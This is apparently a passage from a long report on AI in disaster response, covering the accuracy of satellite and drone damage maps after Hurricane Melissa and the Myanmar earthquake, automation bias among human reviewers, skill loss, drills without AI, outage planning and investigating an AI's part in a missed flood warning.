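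The group also used a model that marks blocked roads. Emergency staff told Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, that people immediately checked roads the map showed as damaged but largely ignored the label for clear roads, which most roads had. They also accepted more errors when the map came earlier. On test images, the model's F1 score was 0.91 for clear roads, 0.26 for fully blocked ones and 0.005 for partly blocked ones. The model hardly ever recognised a partly blocked road, and staff who check only the roads marked as damaged will miss them too.

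Buyers may not ask about such weaknesses. When the team trained 91 disaster practitioners to use the building model, only one of their questions was about how well it performed. They cared more about whether the output would work with their existing software.

### When the pictures disagree

The pictures limit how accurate a damage map can be. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini and colleagues compared the damage labels that people gave 15,814 buildings in drone pictures with those given to the same buildings in satellite pictures, after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian. At least 29% of the labels differed. The two sources gave similar totals for destroyed buildings, but the satellite labels showed far fewer buildings with minor or major damage. When the drone label was major damage, the satellite label was more than twice as likely to be little or no damage as major damage.

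Drone images have pixels a few centimetres wide, compared with 30 centimetres or more for satellite images, so they probably show more of the real damage, though the study had no ground inspections to confirm this. A model could match the satellite labels perfectly and still disagree with a drone survey on three in ten buildings.

Checks of AI damage maps on the ground are rare. The largest that Manzini and colleagues found covered 830 buildings after a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. The AI map had an average precision of 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers converted the inspectors' grades into "damaged" and "undamaged". Average precision summarises a model's precision over all the thresholds at which it could flag a building. These scores are fairly good, but separating damaged buildings from undamaged ones is easier than choosing between four grades, and payments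 often depend on the grade.

### Myanmar and Jamaica

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck near Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city, on 28 March 2025. O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft's AI-assisted damage assessment is playing a pivotal role*, reports that clouds at first hid the city from the satellite. Usable pictures reached Microsoft's AI for Good Lab about a day after the earthquake, and its staff then had to build a model specifically for Mandalay. The model marked 515 buildings as 80–100% damaged and another 1,524 as 20–80% damaged. Microsoft shared the map with aid groups, including the Red Cross, and warned that it needed checking on the ground. AI produced the map quickly, but without the results of such a check, it is unclear how far rescuers could rely on it.

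Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, allows a better comparison with surveys on foot. The table combines figures from *Government Completes First-Ever National High-Resolution Housing Damage Assessment After Hurricane Melissa* (Jamaica's Ministry of Economic Growth and Job Creation, 2025), *Melissa home damage survey ongoing* (Williams, 2025), *Gov’t touts real-time damage assessment updates* (Osbourne, 2025), and the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

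| Time after the hurricane | Assessed so far | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 428,000 buildings | Satellite pictures, with drones to verify them |
| Three weeks | 17,000 households | Household survey |
| Six weeks | More than 50,000 households | Household survey |
| Four and a half months | 100,000 assessments | Household survey, including residents' own reports |

The satellite assessment covered about 61,000 buildings a day, and the survey about 770 households a day in its first three weeks. The survey was still fast by past standards, as its six-week total was more than double what the government had managed eight months after Hurricane Beryl. Surveyors can also see the walls from inside and ask who lives there and what they need, which satellite images don't show.

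The government's announcement credits satellites and drones without mentioning AI. But the United Nations Satellite Centre used an AI tool to score more than 385,000 buildings after the same storm, according to UN Global Pulse, which leads the project behind the tool. The results had a similarity score of 0.84 to 0.94 against maps that analysts had made by hand. The analysts also worked from images, so they and the AI could have missed the same flooding inside homes. The score measures how closely the damage estimates in the two maps rise and fall together from area to area. If it is an ordinary squared correlation, an AI map that found exactly half the damage in every area would still score a perfect 1.

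Headline figures also depend on the definition of damage and the area covered. The government counted 116,000 buildings with severe or catastrophic damage, or 27% of those it assessed. Direct Relief's *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025) gives an AI-assisted estimate that up to 76% of buildings were damaged. Both figures could be right, because the second covers only the areas the storm hit and includes less severe damage. An official who sees the two numbers without that explanation might order far too many or far too few tarpaulins.

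### Why errors fall unevenly

Damage maps are more likely to miss houses in some places than in others. For example, clouds may cover one valley but not the next. Drones can fly below the clouds, but only where someone sends them. Radar satellites work through cloud. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) cites a study by Ainscoe and colleagues that found radar more accurate than ordinary images for mapping earthquake damage.

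Models can also make errors on buildings unlike those in their training data. The drone model learned from American disasters, so it might not recognise a collapsed mud-brick house. It grades only the buildings outlined on the map it receives, so a house missing from that map gets no grade. Both problems could affect informal settlements, where people build quickly and officials rarely update the maps. According to ADF Magazine, Aaron Opdyke, a disaster risk specialist at the World Bank, told a panel that AI is less reliable where governments lack the data it needs.

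Some damage is invisible from above. A house's roof can stay intact when floodwater fills the rooms or an earthquake cracks the columns. If wind tore off the roofs in one district and the sea flooded another, a map made from the air will show more of the damage in the first district.

Social media can fill some of these gaps because residents can report what they see, such as floodwater reaching their windows. PreventionWeb's *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management* describes research that used AI to find clusters of emergency messages among location-tagged posts. After an earthquake in Pakistan, a system called AIDR learned to sort posts from examples that volunteers had labelled. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reports that AIDR scored 80% AUC, meaning it would rank a relevant post above an irrelevant one about four times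 in five.

Better sorting of posts does not help people who cannot post. Suppose 1,000 families need help in each of two towns, and one in ten families with a working phone posts about it. If 60% of families in the first town have a working phone and 5% in the second, the agency sees 60 posts from the first town and five from the second. Melissa did its worst damage in western Jamaica, and UN News (2025) reported that the western parishes had no electricity for weeks. The people in greatest need are often the least connected even before a disaster, as the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) found in the United States. As with emergency calls, a lack of posts from an area is a reason to send someone to check.

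### From a wrong label to a decision

Suppose the sea floods a house in western Jamaica but leaves the roof on, and the map shows the house as undamaged. The table shows how that error could affect a government repair grant and separates what sources document from what is only plausible.

| Step | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|
| The map misses the water damage | Inferred for this house; researchers warn that pictures from above may not show such damage |
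| The government uses the map to guide relief and resources | Documented in its own announcement |
| Assessors reach the family late because its street looks unharmed | Inferred |
| The family cannot get housing aid until an official assessment | Documented |
| An assessor who has seen the map grades the damage too low | Inferred, though automation bias makes it plausible |
| The grade determines the grant | Documented |

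The Jamaica Observer reported the assessment requirement in *Official damage assessment required for Hurricane Melissa housing repair or reconstruction assistance* (2025). A later Jamaica Observer report (2026) lists grants of 75,000 Jamaican dollars for minor damage, 200,000 for major damage and up to 500,000 for severe damage. Grading major damage as minor would therefore cost a family 125,000 dollars.

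The household visit gives someone a chance to correct the map before a grant is paid. Our Today's *Charles Jr clarifies ROOFS programme as aid for owner occupied homes* confirms that the grant process starts with these visits, and the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, calls the household survey the primary evidence for targeting aid. A map error was therefore more likely to delay a grant than to cause a refusal. Aid based on visits can be slow even when AI is not involved. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that some residents of rural St James were still waiting for promised housing help six months after the hurricane, and it did not link the delay to a map.

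The map had a more direct influence on clearing debris. According to UN Global Pulse, the United Nations Development Programme used it to estimate the amount and location of debris within days instead of weeks, and the estimate informed which areas to clear first. This is the best-documented benefit of AI mapping in Jamaica. A neighbourhood missing from the map could have waited longer for its roads to be cleared, but no source reports that this happened.

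Search teams have the least time to correct an error. A team that spends six hours at a building with nobody trapped inside has six fewer hours to search elsewhere. Microsoft is documented as having given the Mandalay map to aid groups. A wrong label could have sent rescuers to the wrong block, but this is only an inference.

The clearest documented harm from wrong labels came from human graders. After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, people graded damage from drone pictures instead of visiting the houses. Manzini and colleagues, citing the National Academies, write that the graders' errors led to the demolition of repairable houses. In the Academies' chapter on lessons learned, local officials say they intend to stop remote inspections because inaccurate ones had caused extra costs and delays. AI labels could cause similar harm if an agency acts on them without a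 visit, and at 23 buildings a minute the errors would add up faster.

### How to check a damage map

The agency should start by checking the areas the map shows as undamaged, because nobody else will look there. In the earlier example, the model left 9,417 buildings unflagged, and 150 of them were destroyed. If inspectors visit 1,000 of the unflagged buildings at random, they should find about 16 destroyed. From that, the agency can estimate that the map missed about 150 destroyed buildings and that its recall is about 70%. Chance could put the recall estimate anywhere from roughly 60% to 80%. At the pace of Jamaica's survey, 1,000 visits would take less than two days.

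Sampling each district separately can reveal unequal recall. If the two districts have 5,000 buildings each, inspectors who visit 500 in each should find about five damaged buildings that the AI missed in the first and eleven in the second. These numbers are too small to prove a difference, but they justify sending a drone or more inspectors to the second district before handing out the last of the shelter kits. The agency should hold some kits back until it has the sample results.

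Every map should show when and how its pictures were taken. The Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025) dataset, for example, lists its two image providers and a date range of 29 October to 2 November. Dates matter most in floods, where water can rise or drain between one picture and the next. Manzini and colleagues had to leave one set of pictures out of their comparison for this reason. Places under cloud or outside the pictures should appear in grey as "not assessed", never in the colour for "undamaged". Software can also reject pictures that are much coarser than those in the training data, which would have caught the Dekle Beach error.

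The map also needs to show a confidence score for each label. These scores are useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about 80 of every 100 buildings marked "destroyed, 80%" are actually destroyed. Manzini and colleagues recommend that models give a range of possible grades, such as "major damage or destroyed", when one image is not enough to determine the grade. The map should also include a note on its intended use. GFDRR, a disaster-recovery partnership that published a remote estimate of Melissa's damage, states that the estimate is no substitute for detailed analysis on the ground.

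Residents need a way to report damage the map missed. Jamaica accepted damage reports from residents, and people could phone to ask about their assessments. Its mapping team also turned field reports sent by WhatsApp into layers on the damage map, according to Drone News Africa (2026). A report should lead to a visit even if the map shows no damage at that address, because those reports correct the map. People without a phone need another way to report damage, such as a paper form at a shelter or a volunteer who walks the streets with no reports.

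## Designing human review that catches AI errors

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing that an AI output is wrong. Agencies and suppliers often give assurances that a person checks every output before anyone acts on it. The value of this check depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs they wrongly overrule.

### How often people catch a machine's errors

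In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, 26 people first met a guide robot in an ordinary task, and half of them saw it navigate badly. When the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke minutes later, all 26 followed the robot. In further tests, the researchers could stop people following it only by having it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The participants may have guessed they were in no danger, or thought the experiment required them to follow, so the result is only suggestive.

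The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger experiment as evidence of automation bias. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

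Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the half expected from random guessing. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. But they caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this half rejected fewer figures. Bengio and colleagues correctly report that the extra effort made people less likely to correct errors, but they omit that these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in a fuller analysis). A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors,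 though fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes.

The military study mentioned earlier, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and were told it came from an AI or a human analyst. They could change their answer after seeing the advice. On the easier aircraft, when the AI was wrong, the public switched to its answer in about 18% of cases and the cadets in about 8%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

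The cadets' training may have helped, but they were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but that may not fully account for so large a difference.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably doesn't reflect widespread distrust. The figure for cadets comes from 516 trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

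Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, a task closer to their own work. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. With AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points on images without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 on images with it.

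The results were less encouraging at the 25% threshold that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In only 29 did an expert follow it from the wrong side to the right one. So although the AI reduced the average error, it led experts across the threshold in the wrong direction slightly more often than in the right one, and the decision to test depends on that threshold. A flood model can likewise improve estimates of water level on average but worsen judgements about whether the water will rise above an embankment.

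The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the chance that a wrong AI estimate will mislead an expert must be higher. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 each), but the countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

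### What carries over to a duty officer at night

Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Much of the evidence for the bias came from paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did a task from their own job, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. These numbers are small, and the survey's groups of biased studies add up to ten instead of nine. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it is a reason not to apply Beck and colleagues' percentages directly to a flood service.

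Expertise does not fully protect reviewers, however. Most of Rosbach and colleagues' participants had more than 15 years' experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in how AI works.

A duty officer knows the rivers and cares what happens to the town, so the officer should be a better checker than an online worker. But the officer's task is harder than those in all three recent experiments, for two reasons. First, a flood model that is badly wrong on one night in fifty gives an officer very little practice at finding errors. Participants had plenty to find, since more than half of the scored figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as was about half of the advice about aircraft. Second, the experiments always gave people an answer to judge, so they did not test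 errors of omission. An experienced officer may therefore be fairly good at judging a doubtful forecast but much worse at noticing that a forecast needs judging.

### The arithmetic of complacency

Suppose a flood service's AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 20 reach the public. The service replaces it with a system that makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. The reviewers come to trust the new system and catch only 20% of its errors, so 16 reach the public. The new system makes 60% fewer errors, but the number reaching the public falls by only 20%. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured both the AI's error rate and the share of errors reviewers catch before and after such a change in a flood service.

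In general, if a system produces *N* outputs, a share *e* of them are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, then *Ne*(1 − *c*) errors get through. A new system lets fewer through than the old one if *e*₂(1 − *c*₂) is less than *e*₁(1 − *c*₁). Rearranging this gives the lowest catch rate at which the new system does no worse:

*c*₂ = 1 − *e*₁(1 − *c*₁)/*e*₂

For the system with 20 errors, the minimum catch rate is 1 − (0.05 × 0.4)/0.02 = 0. Even if the reviewers stopped checking, only 20 errors would get through, as before. If the new system makes 30 errors, the reviewers have to catch at least a third of them to let no more than 20 through. If they catch only 20%, 24 get through, which is four more than before the agency bought the more accurate system.

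Reviewers also change outputs that were right. Suppose they spoil 2% of the correct ones.

| In 1,000 outputs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 20 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 16 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 19 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 36 |

Review removes 11 errors from the old system's output but adds 16 to the new system's. If *w* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, review reduces the number of errors only when *ec* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*). With the new system, reviewers can spoil at most about four correct outputs in a thousand before they add more errors than they remove. The agency should still accept the extra errors if the ones reviewers catch are missed floods and the ones they add are unnecessary phone calls.

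The catch rate can also fall without reviewers becoming complacent, if a new system makes fewer of the errors they catch easily. If 40 of the old system's 50 errors are swapped digits and ten break a rule, reviewers who catch each type at the rates Beck and colleagues found will catch about 36 of the 50, or 72%. If the new system makes the same ten rule errors but no digit errors, the catch rate drops to 31%, although the reviewers are as careful as before. The remedy in that case is to teach them the rule, since telling them to pay more attention would do little.

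### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is for people to decide before they see the AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which showing a recommendation first made people rely on it more, while letting them form their own view first led to better use of the AI and more accurate decisions. But in the aircraft study, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and some still abandoned a correct answer. The flood officer can write down a single number, such as the expected peak, before seeing the AI forecast. This also leaves a record of how often the officer's estimate differs from the forecast.

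Showing the source data lets the reviewer compare the output with the evidence. Beck and colleagues' participants had the original table on the screen, which probably explains why they caught most copying errors. The table didn't help much when they also had to understand a rule. A gauge reading beside the forecast is therefore most useful if the screen also shows the level at which the river becomes dangerous. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people detect wrong recommendations better when the data behind them are shown as categories, so "above the danger mark" may work better than "4.17 metres". They also warn that tired reviewers tend to look only at what an AI has highlighted. An officer who sees source data only for rivers with an alarm will not notice when the AI has failed to raise one.

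Showing reviewers the AI's explanations is a riskier remedy, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people had to escape from a simulated building in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd went another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot. Rosbach and colleagues' experts also saw explanations, including marks on the cells that the AI had detected, and some still followed the AI to an answer on the wrong side of the threshold.

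Other studies have found that explanations help, and Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the kind of explanation matters. Describing what a system can and cannot detect helps a reviewer decide where to look, whereas justifying a particular answer may mainly make that answer more persuasive. Explanations also take time to read, and dispatchers like those in the Copenhagen trial have little to spare. A flood officer would probably gain more from a warning that the model's training data included no rainfall this heavy than from a ranked list of the factors behind the forecast.

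Planted errors are clearly useful for measuring how well people check. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI, but they cite no trial showing that such drills improve checking. The evidence suggests that seeing errors is not enough to make people careful. In Beck and colleagues' study, three wrong figures at the start had no clear effect on participants, and half the people who followed the robot in the robot experiment had just watched it fail.

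Another objection to planting errors in live work comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), who argued in *Ironies of Automation* that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were raised artificially. Airport security partly avoids this problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags, which tests the screener without making the machine look faulty. A false flood forecast during live work is more dangerous, because someone may act on it before learning it is a test. Planting errors in exercises is safer, but the agency needs enough planted errors to estimate how often officers catch them. If officers catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50–70%.

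Finally, reviewers need the time and authority to reject AI outputs. The evidence on time is moderate. The pathologists relied more on AI under a countdown, and Beck and colleagues found in their fuller analysis that people who spent longer were more accurate, though a simple comparison showed almost no relationship. Authority is harder to test in an experiment because participants don't answer to a manager. The effort of rejecting an output clearly matters. If accepting a forecast takes one click and rejecting it takes a form, officers will probably reject fewer forecasts. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct those the first group rejects. On a night shift with one officer, a single button could reject the forecast and alert a second forecaster, and the officer could give the reasons in the morning.

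A reviewer who can reject an AI's output may reject one that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes how the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from their own combat system. Rejecting a flood forecast should therefore lead to another check or a reversible step, such as moving the buses, and never simply to doing nothing.

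The table gives rough, illustrative times for a night with thirty rivers and three hours to decide. An agency should measure its own.

| Remedy | Cost in minutes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | 2 per river, or 60 for all thirty | Rivers near their danger level, plus three others at random |
| Source data beside the forecast | A third of a minute per river, or 10 in all | Every river |
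| Explanation of a particular forecast | 1 per river, or 30 in all | When the officer and the model disagree |
| Warning that conditions are outside the training data | Almost none | Always |
| Planted errors | None during a flood | Exercises |
| Refusing with one button | Almost none for the officer, but perhaps 10 for the second forecaster | Whenever the officer doubts a forecast |

Using the first three on every river would take the officer 100 of the 180 minutes, before any phone calls. Checking source data on every river and deciding first on eight of them would take 26 minutes.

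### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

All these remedies depend on the reviewer being able to do the job without the machine. Bainbridge explained in a 1983 paper why automation tends to weaken that ability. The paper is about factories, power plants and aircraft, but much of it applies to a flood service.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The first difficulty is attention, since studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare signals for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm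 has to do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails.

Taking over is even harder. An operator who runs a process by hand builds up a picture of its current state over time. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get this picture. Someone who has only been watching a screen has to take over without it, when something unusual has gone wrong. Their skills have also weakened from lack of use, although the situation calls for more skill than usual. If a flood officer's AI fails at 8 p.m. and the officer has to decide by 9 p.m., they might spend half of that hour finding out which rivers are rising.

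The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. Agencies may be slow to notice this. Bainbridge wrote that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would lack. The first officers to use an AI flood model can forecast without it, so they make good reviewers, but officers who join ten years later may never have forecast a river themselves.

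### Whether skills fade with AI use

The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. In a Polish study that Sánchez describes, doctors working without AI found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The detection rate fell by six percentage points, or roughly a fifth, though Bengio and colleagues describe the drop as about 6%. The study only compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

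A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
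| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent improvement afterwards disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so they had neither gained nor lost skill. The two studies conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

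Learning with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

Skill loss from using AI is therefore a reasonable worry, but it isn't firmly proven and its size is unknown. Forecasters could be more at risk than these doctors, who still steered the instrument and searched the screen themselves in every examination. An officer who reads an AI forecast instead of making one gets no practice. An agency can check whether its officers are losing skill by testing them without AI before introducing the system and once a year afterwards.

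### Drills without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using simulators where that is impractical. A flood service can do both cheaply.

| How often | Drill | What the agency records |
|---|---|---|
| Every quiet shift | The officer forecasts one river, chosen at random, before opening the AI forecast | Both forecasts and the actual peak |
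| Every month | Officers work through a past flood for two hours with the AI off | Time to the first warning, missed floods and false alarms |
| Twice a year | The exercise leader stops the AI partway through a simulated flood without telling anyone | Time until someone notices, and until the first forecast by hand |
| Once a year, at night | The flood service, call centre and bus depot work through a simulated flood without power, then without a network | Calls that failed, lists that were out of date and tasks that nobody could do |

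The drill on quiet shifts takes about 12 minutes and keeps the method familiar, but it teaches little about floods because the right answer is nearly always that the river will stay low. The monthly replay gives officers practice with floods. It should include some floods they don't remember, and some nights when the forecast was frightening but no flood came.

Drills should also teach more than how to follow a checklist. Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every failure, and that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. An officer who has learned how long water takes to travel from the upper gauge to the town, and not only which button starts the backup, can improvise when the river model, the AI and the checklist are all unavailable.

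The timings show how much an agency can do without AI. If a forecast by hand takes 12 minutes, one officer can cover fifteen of the thirty rivers in three hours. The agency should decide before a flood how to handle the other fifteen. It can arrange to call in a second forecaster, or it can forecast by hand the fifteen rivers that threaten the most people and use a cruder rule for the rest, such as phoning the nearest town when the upstream gauge passes a set level.

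### Planning for outages during a disaster

Outages are more likely during a disaster, because a storm that causes flooding can also bring down power lines and phone masts. Demand rises at the same time, as when a surge of new users overloaded the Turkish earthquake app. There is little direct evidence on backup plans for AI, so the following plan is based mostly on Bainbridge's reasoning and ordinary engineering practice.

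| What fails | What the officer uses | What the agency prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Battery radio, paper maps and a printed table of danger levels for every gauge | A generator above flood level, with fuel for three days, that staff test with everything switched on |
| Network | A conventional river model on a computer in the building, with readings that observers send by radio | The installed model, a satellite phone and observers who know to report every hour if the phones fail |
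| The AI supplier | Forecasts from a national centre, then the conventional model | Access to those forecasts, local copies of the gauge data and a contract that requires notice of changes and shutdowns |

Printed warning templates, including translations, belong with the maps, along with phone numbers for the depot, the call centre and the radio stations. A phone list stored online is useless in the first two cases.

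A backup is useful only if it keeps working when the main system fails. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, the agency is without both for one hour in 10,000. If half of the main system's downtime comes from power cuts that also stop the backup, the agency is without both for at least one hour in 200, which is 50 times as often. Two AI suppliers that rent computers from the same cloud company may also fail together, so the agency should ask each supplier where its system runs.

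Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that the most important readings reach operators by direct wiring instead of through the computer. For a flood service, this means a gauge display with its own radio link that still works when the AI software fails. It also means removing old forecasts from the main screen. If the model normally runs every hour, the software can sound an alarm and turn the river grey on the screen after 90 minutes without a new forecast. The officer can still open the last forecast, with its time in large figures, because at 8 p.m. a forecast from 6 p.m. is better than none if the rain has fallen as predicted.

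The agency also needs a rule for when to switch to the backup, since a supplier will often say that service will return in a few minutes. If forecasting the fifteen most dangerous rivers by hand takes three hours and the officer has to decide by 9 p.m., work has to start by 6 p.m. Two officers starting at 7 p.m. could cover only twenty rivers between them. A simple rule is to start the backup and call in the second forecaster as soon as the alarm sounds, because the agency loses very little if the AI comes back ten minutes later.

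Staff also need a rule for returning to the AI after an outage. Its first forecasts may lack the readings from the hours it missed, but they will look the same on the screen as any others. The officer should keep using the backup until the gauge data are complete and the new forecasts agree with current levels on several rivers, then tell everyone on the shift which forecast is in use.

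## Investigating AI's part in a disaster and assigning responsibility

Even a well-drilled agency will miss some floods, and people will then ask whether its AI was to blame. An investigator should preserve the records first, because some of the evidence disappears within hours. The investigator should then, in order, rebuild the timeline, find out what each person could have known, and estimate what would have happened without the AI system.

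### Preserving the records

The officer on duty will still be dealing with the flood, so the agency should name someone else in advance to save the records. That person makes copies that nobody can edit.

| What to keep | How agencies lose it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, such as gauge readings and typed requests, as they stood at the time | Staff later correct faulty readings, so a rerun uses better data than the model had |
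| The model version and its settings | The supplier updates or withdraws the model |
| Outputs, including every run that raised no alarm | New forecasts overwrite old ones, and a language model may write something different when someone repeats the request |
| What staff saw on screens, phones and paper | The screen refreshes, and the software keeps no picture of it |

The last row matters because the screen can show a correct forecast wrongly, for example by colouring the river green using another river's danger level. The supplier may hold the only copy of the model, so the contract should require it to keep a copy of the version that was in use during any disaster.

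Investigators should interview staff separately and soon, since memories change once people know the outcome. Under international rules, air accident investigators work solely to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others, which makes pilots more willing to admit mistakes. A flood service can similarly have different people run the investigation and any disciplinary case. Bereaved families may suspect a cover-up, so the service should publish the findings even if it keeps the interviews private.

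### The timeline and what people could have known

Clocks on phones, servers and radios can differ by minutes, so the investigator first corrects all the times to one standard. The timeline should also record separately when a message was sent, when it arrived and when someone read it. In the Baltimore County inquiry, for example, the principal read the cancellation long after the safety staff had issued it.

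Suppose the river floods a district with 1,000 residents, and the records show this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | The AI forecasts a peak a metre too low, which would flood only the lowest streets |
| 6:40 p.m. | The officer opens the forecast |
| 7:10 p.m. | The officer warns the 400 people in those streets |
| 7:30 p.m. | An upstream gauge rises above the level in the forecast |
| 8:50 p.m. | The officer opens the gauge reading |
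| 9:00 p.m. | The last moment to begin evacuating the whole district |
| 2:00 a.m. | The river floods the whole district |

The officer could have seen the gauge reading 80 minutes earlier. Whether it was reasonable to expect that depends on what else the officer was doing and whether anything on the main screen gave a reason to look. The reading stands out to anyone who knows about the flood, but at 7:30 p.m. it was one among readings for thirty rivers.

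Safety investigators use a substitution test to correct for hindsight. They show other officers who do not know the outcome the same screens, in the same order and at the same speed. If seven out of ten also open the gauge reading too late, replacing the officer would do little to prevent the next missed flood. If all ten open it by 7:45 p.m., the investigator has reason to ask what this officer was doing.

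### Estimating what would have happened without the AI

Suppose each resident had a 2% risk of dying without a warning and a 0.5% risk with one. The AI system led to warnings for 400 of the 1,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 400 × 0.005 + 600 × 0.02 = 14. If the agency's old method would have warned 700, the expected number under that method is 700 × 0.005 + 300 × 0.02 = 9.5. On these assumptions, using the AI system raised the expected number of deaths by 4.5.

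Multiplying the 300 people who lost a warning by the 1.5 percentage points that a warning takes off their risk gives the same answer in fewer steps. The 700 is the hardest number to establish because nobody observed it. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed alternative.

| Assumed alternative to the AI | People warned | Expected deaths | Effect of using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
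| No forecast at all | 0 | 20 | 6 fewer deaths |
| The old method, with a tired officer | 300 | 15.5 | 1.5 fewer |
| The old method as it usually worked | 700 | 9.5 | 4.5 more |
| The AI and the old method side by side | 900 | 6.5 | 7.5 more |

A supplier will tend to favour the first row and a claimant's lawyer the last. The best way to decide whether the AI contributed to these deaths is to compare it with what the agency would actually have used in its place that night. The comparison in the last row instead shows whether the agency could have used the AI more safely.

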